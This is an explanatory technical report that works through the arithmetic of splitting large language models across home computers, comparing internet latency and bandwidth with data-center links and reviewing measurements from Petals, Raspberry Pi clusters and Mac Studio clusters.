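# Can home computers linked over the internet run one large AI model at a usable speed?

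## What must travel between machines when one model is split across them?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during a long training process and fixed afterwards. The largest models that anyone may download have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, often more than one chip's memory can hold, so companies run them in data centers on groups of chips joined by very fast links. A smaller line of work tries to do the same with personal computers and the public internet. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) presented Petals, a system in which volunteers each host part of one model. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), from the start-up Prime Intellect, previews similar software for consumer graphics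 cards. Whether such a pool runs at a usable speed depends on what data the machines must send each other, how much of it there is, and how often they must wait for it.

### How a model writes one token

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Nearly all current models are transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of identical layers. Each layer has an attention block, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. A token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The first layer transforms this vector and passes the result, called an activation, to the second layer, and so on through the stack. After the last layer,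 the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and feeds it into the first layer for the next pass.

Slow links delay generation in this loop because the 101st token is part of the input for the 102nd, so the pass for the 102nd cannot start until the pass for the 101st has gone through every layer. Training is easier in this respect, because the whole text already exists and all its tokens can move through the layers together. According to Borzunov and colleagues, a model with *n* layers on separate machines needs on the order of *n* communication rounds to train on a text of *t* tokens, and on the order of *n* × *t* to generate one. Four machines generating a 500-token answer would therefore send about 2,000 messages, and each has to arrive before the next can leave.

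Attention would make things much worse without a shortcut. Every new token has to take account of all the earlier ones, and a naive program would push the entire text through the model again at each step. In practice the software saves two vectors per token in every layer, a "key" and a "value", and reuses them. This store is the KV cache. With it, only the newest token has to travel through the layers. The price is memory:

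KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the two bytes of a 16-bit number. The heads are parallel units inside the attention block. For Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with 40 layers, 40 heads and a head size of 128, Prime Intellect calculates 0.82 MB per token, or 3.35 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. Newer designs shrink the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Patel and Singh give a figure of only 1.3 GB for the much larger Llama 3 70B at about the same length, though its cache still grows to 42.9 GB at 128,000 tokens. Each machine keeps the cache for its own layers, so the cache doesn't normally travel between machines.

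The cache also divides the work into two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy because each weight fetched from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens. During decoding, each fetched weight is used for only one token, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle while the chip waits for its own memory. Decoding is therefore slow even on a single machine.

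### Why one machine is not enough

The memory that a model's weights occupy follows from a short formula:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one example. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives two sizes for it: 744 billion parameters, which is Z.ai's figure for this family of models, and 753 billion, which is the count from the published files. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller figure comes to 1,488 GB. Engineers can round the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization, and Patel and Singh report that good methods get down to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 still needs at least 372 GB.

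Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to its data sheet, *Kimi K3*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, is the same size. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further and replaced some of its full-attention layers with sparser ones, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. For 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula gives 1,400 GB at 4 bits, but Spheron, a cloud provider, counted 1,561 GB for Kimi K3's actual files. Quantized files also contain scaling factors, and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision, so the formula's result is best treated as a minimum. It also excludes the KV cache.

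Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are both mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so each step uses about 104 billion of its parameters. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion. This greatly reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but the machines must still hold all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones.

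Home computers fall far short of these sizes. The best regular count is the monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, Valve's games shop, who probably own better machines than most households. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 survey, 35.0% of systems had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.8% had 12 GB, 17.1% had 16 GB and only 2.3% had 24 GB. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks that month's extreme swings in graphics memory look like a sampling error or a change in detection. In the July survey, according to TechRadar, 36% of users had 16 GB or more and 47% had 8 GB or less, but HotHardware suspects that the 16 GB group includes many machines whose integrated graphics borrow from main memory. None of these corrections would make a large model fit. Main memory, the relevant limit on a laptop without a separate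 graphics card, is most often 16 GB (41.4% of systems in November) or 32 GB (37.4%).

By simple division, the 4-bit weights of GLM-5.3 would fill about 23 graphics cards of 16 GB, and the published files of Kimi K3 would fill nearly 100. A single layer of Kimi K3 averages almost 17 GB, which leaves no room to work on a 16 GB card. One machine can still run a model too large for its card by offloading, which means keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and loading them into the processor as needed, but it must load them again for every pass. The alternative is to keep a different part of the model permanently in each machine's memory and send the intermediate results between machines.

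### Where to cut

Tensor parallelism gives each machine a slice of every layer. The machines do their shares of a layer's arithmetic at the same time, but they must all exchange partial results before any can begin the next layer. Data centers mostly keep this method inside one server or a tightly connected group of chips.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. Each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends the activation to the machine holding the next stage. Each of these network transfers is called a hop. This method needs just one message per stage for each token, but in a single conversation only one machine works at a time.

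Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing different experts on different machines. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the activation goes to the machines that hold the selected experts, and the experts' outputs come back for the model to combine. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 92 are mixture-of-experts layers.

For a model of 93 layers on machines A, B and C, the path of one token looks like this:

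```
Tensor:    layer 1 (a third each on A, B, C) → exchange → layer 2 (a third each) → exchange → ... → layer 93
Pipeline:  A (layers 1-31) → B (layers 32-62) → C (layers 63-93) → next token
Expert:    layer 1 → router → chosen experts on A, B, C → combine → layer 2 → router → ...
```

However the model is split, the weights cross the network only once, when a machine joins and downloads its part. After that, the machines send each other activations, or pieces of them, which are small. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, one token's activation is a vector of 12,288 numbers, or 24 KiB at 16 bits per number. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters, but its vectors have only 7,168 numbers, or 14 KiB. Adding experts to a model increases its parameter count without increasing the data sent from one layer to the next.

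### What one transfer costs

The time for a message to get across has two parts:

transfer time = latency + data ÷ bandwidth

Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Prime Intellect designs its software for internet latencies of 100 milliseconds. At that latency, a home connection with an assumed upload speed of 20 megabits per second would take about 110 ms to deliver a 24 KiB activation, made up of 100 ms of latency and about 10 ms of transmission. Halving the latency would save 50 ms, while doubling the bandwidth would save only about 5 ms.

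During prefill of a long prompt, bandwidth matters far more than latency. A prompt of 2,000 tokens produces 2,000 activations per hop, about 49 MB in all, which the same connection needs some 20 seconds to upload. A faster internet subscription may therefore speed up prefill greatly but do very little for the answer that follows, which depends mostly on latency.

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, which come to 20 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it would read 20 GB in about 6 ms. Consumer cards are slower, but even at several times 6 ms, the computing would take less time than one 100 ms message.

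### Two kinds of speed

Single-stream speed is the number of tokens per second that one conversation receives. Aggregate throughput is the total for all the conversations a system serves at once. People often quote one when they mean the other, though the two can differ widely. If a pool of home computers serves 50 users at 2 tokens per second each, its aggregate throughput is 100 tokens per second, but each user still waits half a second per token.

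The gap arises because arithmetic units sit idle during decoding. Once a chip has fetched a weight from memory, it can apply it to several conversations in nearly the same time as to one. Prime Intellect calculates throughput as the number of conversations processed together divided by the time for one step, so throughput rises almost in proportion to the number of conversations as long as the step time barely changes. On an H100, this holds for the weights up to about 295 conversations, beyond which arithmetic becomes the limit. Memory usually runs out much sooner, since every conversation needs its own KV cache. By Prime Intellect's calculation, a 24 GB card running the small Llama 2 7B at 16 bits has room for only four conversations of 4,096 tokens.

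In a third arrangement, every computer runs its own small model, and someone adds up the output. This needs almost no network communication, and the total can also reach an impressive number of tokens per second, but it gives nobody access to a large model.

### What counts as usable

An adult reads English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so a chatbot that generates a little over 5 tokens per second writes about as fast as its user reads. This is a lenient standard for current models, because many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Kimi K3 always does. If the model generates 5 tokens per second and its reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, the user waits almost seven minutes for the first word of the reply.

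Agents need more. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors, and people don't read most of what it writes. One such task might produce 50,000 tokens. This is a moderate assumption, since the tests in Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) limit output to between about 64,000 and 164,000 tokens, though a typical run may stay well below the limit.

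| Single-stream speed | Words per minute | 500-token reply | 50,000-token agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens/s | 90 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 5 tokens/s | 225 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 30 tokens/s | 1,350 | 17 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 100 tokens/s | 4,500 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |

These times cover only writing. An agent also has to read files and the output of the programs it runs, which adds prefill and, on a slow uplink, more waiting.

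Commercial services are in the lower half of this table. Z.ai's model card, which compares models under a time limit, uses speeds measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 47 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and 40 for Kimi K3. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) gives 90 for GLM-5.3. A pool of home computers that reached 30 tokens per second in a single conversation would therefore be a little slower than the services customers already pay for. At 5 tokens per second, it would suit a patient user who reads along. At 2, it could still finish an agent's task overnight if none of the computers dropped out.

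## What does a data-center link provide that a home connection does not?

Data centers also have to split large models across many chips, so they have to deal with latency and bandwidth. Their operators keep latency low and bandwidth high by packing the chips into one cabinet. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. Its links are so fast that software can treat the chips almost as a single large chip.

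### Seventy-two chips in one rack

NVIDIA's current scale-up domain is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Each GPU has 288 GB of its own memory. NVIDIA specifies a bandwidth of 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s for the whole rack over NVLink, the connection between the GPUs. These figures count both directions, so a GPU can send 1.5 TB/s while receiving the same amount. Six GPUs together have enough memory for the published files of Kimi K3.

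Older articles give a higher figure for Rubin's NVLink bandwidth. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), citing ServeTheHome, reports that NVIDIA lowered it from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU in the final specifications. That is still more than triple the 0.9 TB/s of the H100's generation, two generations earlier, and the largest NVLink domain has grown from 8 GPUs to 72. The domain may stay at that size for a while. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report that circuit-board problems have delayed the next rack design.

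Besides raw speed, a data center provides switch chips that connect every GPU to every other at full NVLink speed, so no pair has to share a slow path. NVIDIA's switches can also do arithmetic, whereas a home router only forwards packets. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a partial sum, and all of them need the total. The switches can add the partial sums in transit and send the total to every GPU, an operation called an all-reduce.

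Traffic between racks uses a slower network, either InfiniBand or a data-center form of Ethernet. It gives each GPU 0.45 TB/s, again counting both directions, or 15% of its NVLink bandwidth. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports that on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California, NVIDIA's standard communication library, NCCL, did all-reduces quickly inside one server but scaled poorly across several. The same study found that for messages of 512 KB to 1 MB, NCCL was 1.5 to 2 times slower between servers than an older supercomputing library.

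### The delay of a small exchange

Peak bandwidth is a poor guide to decoding speed because the messages are too small to fill the link. When a 70-billion-parameter model handles eight conversations at once, each all-reduce handles about 128 KB. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, includes a benchmark of four H100s connected by NVLink, in which every GPU sent data to every other with payloads from 1 KiB to 1 GiB. Bandwidth was close to zero for the smallest messages and reached 80 to 90% of its peak only when each link carried 16 to 32 MiB at a time. Even the smallest payloads took at least 25 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) to exchange.

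The host computer spent 15 to 17 of those 25 µs issuing the command, which leaves 8 to 10 µs for the GPUs and NVLink. Software can remove much of the host's share by recording a sequence of GPU commands once and replaying it, which is how *flash-comm* (2026) measures its all-reduces. NVIDIA also reports that newer NCCL routines cut the delay of small messages within one NVLink domain by up to a factor of nine. The 25 µs figure is therefore probably high for a well-tuned current rack.

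Engineers are still working on the remaining latency. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) compares several communication libraries against a measured hardware minimum, on groups of 2 to 64 GPUs in the previous generation of the 72-GPU rack. One test sends messages of only 128 bytes, so small that latency accounts for almost all of the time.

### Why a microsecond matters

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate how fast decoding could run if hardware and software wasted nothing. They work at NVIDIA, which sells fast links, but their model, LIMINAL, is simple enough to check by hand. It has three main parts:

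```
time per token = max(computing time, memory time) + exposed delay

memory time    = (weights + KV cache) ÷ total memory bandwidth
exposed delay  = delay per exchange × exchanges per layer × layers
                 + delay per hop × pipeline stages
```

The first line takes the larger of two times because a chip can compute while it loads the next weights. The exposed delay is added to that because the chips are idle until they receive each other's results. The speed for one user is 1 divided by the time per token.

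Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each with a delay of 0.2 µs in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 µs in larger groups. These delays come from fast specialized hardware and are well below those measured on the H100s.

When Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers, runs on 128 chips that each read memory at 4 TB/s, reading the weights and a short conversation's cache takes about 0.72 ms per token at one byte per parameter. The chips also wait 1.5 µs for each of the 378 exchanges, which adds 0.57 ms, almost half the total of 1.29 ms. This gives 776 tokens per second, which is the figure in the study.

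The study's results for a single user with 4,096 tokens of context are:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 tokens/s | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 52 | 196 | 661 |

More chips help because each reads a smaller part of the model, and the parts load at the same time. This works only while the exchanges stay short. Putting other delays into the same formula, for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips, gives these speeds with today's memory and with a future type that is 7.5 times faster:

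| Delay per exchange | Memory at 4 TB/s per chip | Memory at 30 TB/s per chip | Gain from faster memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 µs | 1,255 tokens/s | 5,820 tokens/s | 4.6 times |
| 1 µs | 910 | 2,110 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 µs | 776 | 1,510 | 1.9 times |
| 10 µs | 222 | 258 | 1.2 times |

With delays of 10 µs, faster memory barely helps because the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that exposed delays must be around 1 µs, or else they "make the memory bandwidth ineffective".

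Getting the full benefit of very fast memory requires that, but a much longer delay can still be worth accepting. The study found that with today's memory, 128 chips with slow exchanges beat 8 chips with fast ones at every delay it tried, up to 10 µs. By the same formula, the advantage for Llama 3 405B disappears at about 29 µs per exchange, beyond which a user would be better off with the 8 chips.

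All these speeds are upper limits. The study's model leaves out software overhead and assumes that chips always start loading the next weights before they need them. Commercial services also serve many users at once, which lowers the speed for each. In the study's calculation, 128 chips running Llama 3 405B for as many users as fit in memory produce 337,000 tokens per second in total, but only 28 for each user. The 40 to 115 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for commercial models are therefore consistent with links that allow much higher speeds.

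### What home connections deliver

Internet providers advertise download speed, but a machine in a split model also has to upload, and most home connections upload more slowly. Ookla's *UK Broadband Network Performance Report H1 2026* (2026), based on millions of consumer speed tests, shows how large the difference is:

| Provider | Download | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| BT full fibre | 258 Mbit/s | 70 Mbit/s |
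| Virgin Media (mostly cable) | 273 | 51 |
| Vodafone | 167 | 69 |
| Sky | 101 | 29 |
| TalkTalk | 68 | 19 |

Virgin Media has the fastest downloads in this group, but its uploads are less than a fifth as fast because cable networks have traditionally reserved most of their capacity for downloads. The legal minimum is much lower than any of these averages. Eligible British households can demand at least 10 Mbit/s down and 1 Mbit/s up, according to Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026). For American-style pools, *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts residential contributors at 20 to 500 Mbit/s. It also says that sending 5 MB takes 25 to 200 ms on a typical home uplink. That is too optimistic for its own range, since 5 MB would take 80 ms at 500 Mbit/s and 2 seconds at 20 Mbit/s.

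Latency depends on the route. A message from one home to another crosses the sender's Wi-Fi and local access line, the provider's network, often an exchange point where providers hand traffic to each other, and then similar links at the other end. Two neighbors with different providers may therefore exchange data through a city hundreds of kilometers away. A round trip from a wired home connection to a server in the same region typically takes 10 to 30 ms. Mobile connections usually take longer and vary more, because many phones share the radio channel and signal strength changes.

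These delays grow when the line is busy. If someone in the house is uploading a video, the router may have 500 KB of data waiting when an activation arrives. The activation would wait behind that data for about 210 ms at TalkTalk's average upload speed and about 57 ms at BT's. The model's own software can cause the same kind of queue by sending a long prompt.

Packet loss adds irregular delays. When a packet is lost, the sender has to detect the loss and send the packet again, which takes at least one more round trip. If each token has to wait for many messages, even a small share of late messages can delay many tokens. With 1% of messages late and 20 messages per token, about 18% of tokens would have at least one late message.

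Data-center networks avoid most of this with RDMA, a technique in which the network card writes data straight into the memory of a GPU in another machine. Chen and colleagues explain that RDMA is rarely possible across the open internet because it needs a network that does not lose packets and because internet encryption runs on the CPU. Home machines must instead copy each activation from the GPU to main memory before sending it, and the receiving machine must copy it from main memory to its own GPU. Chen and colleagues measured only about 3 ms in total for this copying, so the internet connection between the machines was a much larger problem than the lack of RDMA.

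### The two side by side

Chen and colleagues also compared data-center and internet links directly. They split LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, across three gaming cards and ran it with Petals, first in a data center with 45 Gbit/s Ethernet and then across sites in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The internet links carried 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s. Sending 416 KB per stage took 10.06 ms in the data center and 57.91 ms over the internet. In the internet run, network transfers made up 56.6% of the inference time.

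The table lists this result with the other figures. The home latency is an assumed 20 ms round trip between two homes in the same region, or 10 ms one way.

| | Data center | Home or internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending rate, inside a rack and BT fibre | 1.5 TB/s per GPU | 70 Mbit/s | 170,000 |
| Sending rate, inside a rack and TalkTalk | 1.5 TB/s per GPU | 19 Mbit/s | 630,000 |
| Sending rate, between racks and BT fibre | 0.225 TB/s per GPU | 70 Mbit/s | 26,000 |
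| Small exchange, as measured on four H100s | 25 µs | 10 ms | 400 |
| Small exchange, as assumed in LIMINAL for large groups | 1.5 µs | 10 ms | 6,700 |
| 416 KB per stage, with Petals in both places | 10.06 ms | 57.91 ms | 5.8 |

The last ratio is surprisingly small, which reflects Petals more than data-center links. At 45 Gbit/s, 416 KB takes less than 0.1 ms to send, so nearly all of the 10 ms was presumably overhead in Petals' software, which its developers wrote for the internet. The internet result also depends on the load. The 416 KB came from a batch of 32 requests and would take about 44 ms to send over the slower link. One conversation would send about 13 KB, which would take 1.4 ms.

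### What better broadband can fix

Bandwidth is the larger gap in the table and the easier one to narrow. ISPreview's *H1 2026 Study Names Top UK Fastest Mobile and Home Broadband ISPs* (2026) found that all providers improved in the first half of 2026, and ISPreview suspects most of the gain came from customers moving from copper lines to full fibre. It expects Openreach, which runs Britain's largest fixed network, to introduce faster multi-gigabit services in 2027.

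Such upgrades would mainly speed up prefill. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, uploading Kimi K3's activations at each hop takes 12 seconds at TalkTalk's average speed, 3.3 seconds at BT's and 0.23 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. During decoding, moving from BT's average speed to 1 Gbit/s would cut the time per hop only from 11.6 to 10.1 ms, because 10 ms of that is the assumed latency.

Households can reduce some of the latency. An Ethernet cable avoids Wi-Fi delays, a fibre line usually has lower latency than copper or cable, and a router with good queue management can send small packets ahead of a large upload. Providers could also exchange traffic closer to their customers, but none of these measures shortens the distance between the machines.

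### What it cannot fix

Light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, or 200 meters per microsecond. This sets a minimum delay for any distance, even with perfect equipment and an unlimited subscription:

| Distance in a straight line | Minimum one way | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m, within a rack | 0.01 µs | 0.02 µs |
| 200 m | 1 µs | 2 µs |
| 30 km, across a large city | 0.15 ms | 0.3 ms |
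| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| 5,600 km, London to New York | 28 ms | 56 ms |
| 17,000 km, London to Sydney | 85 ms | 170 ms |

Real cables follow roads, railways and coastlines, so actual minimum delays are higher. A faster medium would help only a little. Light in a vacuum travels 300 meters per microsecond, so even a straight vacuum link would need 3.3 ms to cover 1,000 km.

Inside a rack, distance adds only about a hundredth of a microsecond of delay. Nearly all the rest comes from chips and software, which engineers are improving. Between homes 1,000 km apart, distance adds 5 ms that no one can reduce, which is 5,000 times the microsecond that Davies and colleagues ask for. Machines that must exchange data within 1 µs can be at most 200 meters apart, even if their electronics add no delay.

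A pool that accepts only members from one city would have less delay. Distance would account for only about 0.15 ms, so most of a 10 ms delay would come from access lines, Wi-Fi and routing. Good fibre connections could in principle reduce the total to a few milliseconds. However, there would be far fewer machines to choose from.

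## Can home machines share the work inside each layer?

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the machines, so each one reads less of the model from memory for each token. In calculations by Davies and colleagues, this let 128 chips serve a single user many times faster than 8. A pool of home computers could in principle also generate text faster with each computer that joined. But the machines must exchange results inside every layer, so they gain speed only if these exchanges take less time than sharing the work saves.

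### How to cut a layer

Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the activation by large tables of weights, called matrices. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the weights for one output are (5, 6, −4, −2). If machine A holds the first two weights and machine B the last two, A computes 5 + 12 = 17 and B computes −12 − 8 = −20. The output is the sum of these two results, −3, which neither machine has.

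The machines can't carry on separately and add their results later, because the next step often gives a different answer when applied to the parts instead of the total. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. If two machines hold 17 and −20, the total is −3, so the step should give 0. Applied to each number separately, it gives 17 and 0, which add up to 17. The machines therefore need an all-reduce to get the total before they go on.

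There is a second way to cut a matrix. If a machine has the whole input and all the weights for some of the outputs, it can finish those outputs alone. The standard scheme combines the two cuts so that the machines have to talk as little as possible. A feed-forward network has an expanding step, a non-linear step and a contracting step. The software cuts the expanding matrix by outputs and the contracting one by inputs:

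```
machine i computes:  partial_i = f(x × A_i) × B_i
all-reduce:          output = partial_1 + partial_2 + ... + partial_N
```

Here *x* is the activation, *A_i* and *B_i* are machine *i*'s shares of the two matrices, and *f* is the non-linear step. Each machine computes its partial result from *x* without data from the others. Attention can be split in a similar way because its heads are independent of each other. Each machine computes some of the heads, stores their part of the KV cache, and multiplies their results by its share of an output matrix.

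That leaves one all-reduce after attention and another after the feed-forward network. The machines can't postpone either one, because each block begins by rescaling the activation according to its overall size, which requires the complete vector. *TPI-LLM* (Li, Guizani and colleagues, 2024) uses this same cycle, which has one fewer exchange per layer than Davies and colleagues assumed.

### Eighty layers, 160 exchanges

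A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and so needs 160 exchanges for every token. They must happen one after another, so their delays add up:

| Delay per exchange | Waiting per token | Speed limit for one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µs | 0.8 ms | 1,250 tokens/s |
| 50 µs | 8 ms | 125 |
| 300 µs | 48 ms | 21 |
| 1 ms | 160 ms | 6 |
| 5 ms | 0.8 s | 1.3 |
| 20 ms | 3.2 s | 0.3 |

These limits assume that computing takes no time. At a round-trip time of 20 ms, typical between homes in one region, a 500-token reply would take 27 minutes and a 50,000-token agent task would take 44 hours.

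Each exchange takes a full round trip if all the machines send their partial results to one of them, which adds them up and returns the total. If the machines instead send their results directly to each other and each does the addition, an exchange takes only the one-way delay of 10 ms, which adds up to 1.6 seconds per token, but every machine has to upload a separate copy to each of the others. To write 5 tokens per second, the pool would have to finish each exchange in 1.25 ms. Even a pool of fibre customers in one city, with a delay of perhaps 3 ms, would be limited to about 2 tokens per second.

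Faster broadband would help little because the messages are small. The activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KiB at 16 bits each. Uploading it takes 1.9 ms at BT's average speed and 0.13 ms at 1 Gbit/s. With one upload per exchange, the faster line would reduce the time per token from 3.5 to 3.2 seconds.

When the machines read the prompt, each exchange carries the activations of all the prompt's tokens, so each machine must upload at least 5.2 GB over the 160 exchanges for a 2,000-token prompt. That takes 10 minutes at BT's average speed and 42 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. Pipeline parallelism would upload only 33 MB per hop for the same prompt.

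### Why it can work on slow computers

Despite this arithmetic, Li and colleagues argue that tensor parallelism suits weak home devices better than splitting the model by layers. They first tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four laptops linked by a 178 Mbit/s local network. When each laptop held a block of layers, communication took only 2% of the time, but three of the four laptops were idle at any moment. With tensor parallelism, communication took 70% of the time, but the laptops still finished sooner.

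Tensor parallelism probably saved little time. If four laptops did the arithmetic in exactly a quarter of the time, these percentages imply that it cut the total time by about 18%. The gain would have disappeared if communication had taken a third longer.

In a second test, four different laptops shared a Wi-Fi router and ran Llama 2 7B. An all-reduce took 14 ms, close to the delay between homes. With two all-reduces in each of the 32 layers, communication took 0.9 seconds per token. The laptops produced a token every 5 seconds, against 8 seconds for a MacBook Pro working alone with the same software. All of them calculated on their ordinary processors at 32 bits per number and kept loading weights from disk, so communication was a modest part of the total time. A 16 GB graphics card can read the same model's 4-bit weights in roughly 10 ms. Sharing the work among four such cards over that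 Wi-Fi network would be much slower than using one, because it would save a few milliseconds of reading per token but add 900 ms of communication.

Li and colleagues also emulated eight weak devices on server processors, with links of 300 Mbit/s and a delay of 1 ms each. Llama 2 70B took 26.1 seconds per token. Raising the bandwidth to 1 Gbit/s barely changed its speed, while more devices or more processor cores helped a lot. (The paper puts each message at 256 KB, but 8,192 numbers of 32 bits make 256 kilobits, or 32 KB, so the messages were even smaller than it says.)

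The route of the messages mattered more than the bandwidth. Data centers often pass partial sums around a ring, which uses bandwidth efficiently but takes many steps. With eight devices in this network, a ring crosses 56 links one after another, a tree crosses 16, and a star, in which all devices send their sums to one device, crosses 8. At 1 ms per link and 160 exchanges per token, the ring adds 9 seconds of delay to each token and the star adds 1.3 seconds. Galaxy, an earlier tensor-parallel system built on a ring, was slower in these tests than splitting the model by layers.

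### Raspberry Pis on Ethernet

Distributed-llama is an open-source program that applies tensor parallelism to cheap computers on an Ethernet network. Its developer, b4rtaz, published separate times for computing and data transfer on Raspberry Pis, credit-card-sized computers. In one series, which appears to cover one, two, four and eight boards, the times per token were:

| Computing | Transfer | Total |
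|---|---|---|
| 1,308 ms | 2 ms | 1,310 ms |
| 739 ms | 53 ms | 792 ms |
| 459 ms | 34 ms | 493 ms |
| 297 ms | 290 ms | 586 ms |

Computing time fell at every step, but in the last one transfer time rose by more than computing time fell. A fault in the set-up may have caused part of that rise. Another user got much shorter transfer times after finding that weak power supplies were slowing his boards, and b4rtaz replied that his own chargers and router were not the best either.

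Later results are much better. *Qwen3 30B A3B Hits 13 token/s on 4xRaspberry Pi 5* (b4rtazz, 2025) reports a usable 13 tokens per second on four inexpensive boards. The wired network helps a great deal, and so does the model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. At this speed a token takes 77 ms, so if the program makes two exchanges in each of the model's 48 layers, each exchange must take less than 0.8 ms. If the boards were in four different homes and each exchange took 20 ms, a token would take about 2 seconds.

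A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is much harder for such boards to run. In *I regret building this $3000 Pi AI cluster*, Geerling got 0.85 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Pis, and the output was sometimes gibberish. He had ten boards but could use only eight, because Distributed-llama can't use more machines than the model has key-value heads, and 70-billion-parameter Llama models have eight. Other software can avoid this limit by storing copies of a head on several machines. Still, it shows that a layer can't be split into any number of pieces, and the 4-bit weights of GLM-5.3 would need about 23 cards of 16 GB.

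### Macs with a faster link

Apple's desktop computers provide a cleaner test of the network's role, because a software update changed the link but not the computers or cables. Before December 2025, Macs joined by Thunderbolt cables exchanged data through macOS's ordinary network software. Version 26.2 added remote direct memory access (RDMA), which data centers already use. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, says this cut latency from 300 µs to less than 50 µs.

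*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of RDMA with a standard connection. Weinbach ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on four Mac Studios that together cost almost $40,000. With RDMA, he got about 25 tokens per second. He writes that the standard connection "would have" the model run at 5, so it is unclear whether he measured that speed.

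Geerling's latencies don't fully explain a drop that large. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so it needs 122 exchanges per token. Going back from 50 to 300 µs per exchange would add about 30 ms to the 40 ms that each token took, for a speed of about 14 tokens per second. Either the old software delayed each exchange by much more than 300 µs, or the reported 5 tokens per second is too low. In both cases, bandwidth didn't limit the slow mode, which still ran over a cable that carries 50 to 60 Gbit/s in practice, over 700 times BT's average upload speed.

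Geerling tested the same kind of cluster with exo, an open-source program that links computers to run one model. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost from new RDMA* lists some of his results in tokens per second:

| Model | 1 Mac | 2 Macs | 4 Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |

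Tensor parallelism speeds up a single conversation on hardware that a person can buy, though four Macs were only about 1.5 times as fast as one. The programmer antirez had bet that it was "not viable at all" between two Apple computers, which seems too pessimistic given these results. The exact gain is uncertain because the one-Mac and four-Mac runs may have used different versions of DeepSeek V3.1. The exo documentation labels the four-Mac run as 8-bit, and at 8 bits the model would not fit into a single Mac's 512 GB.

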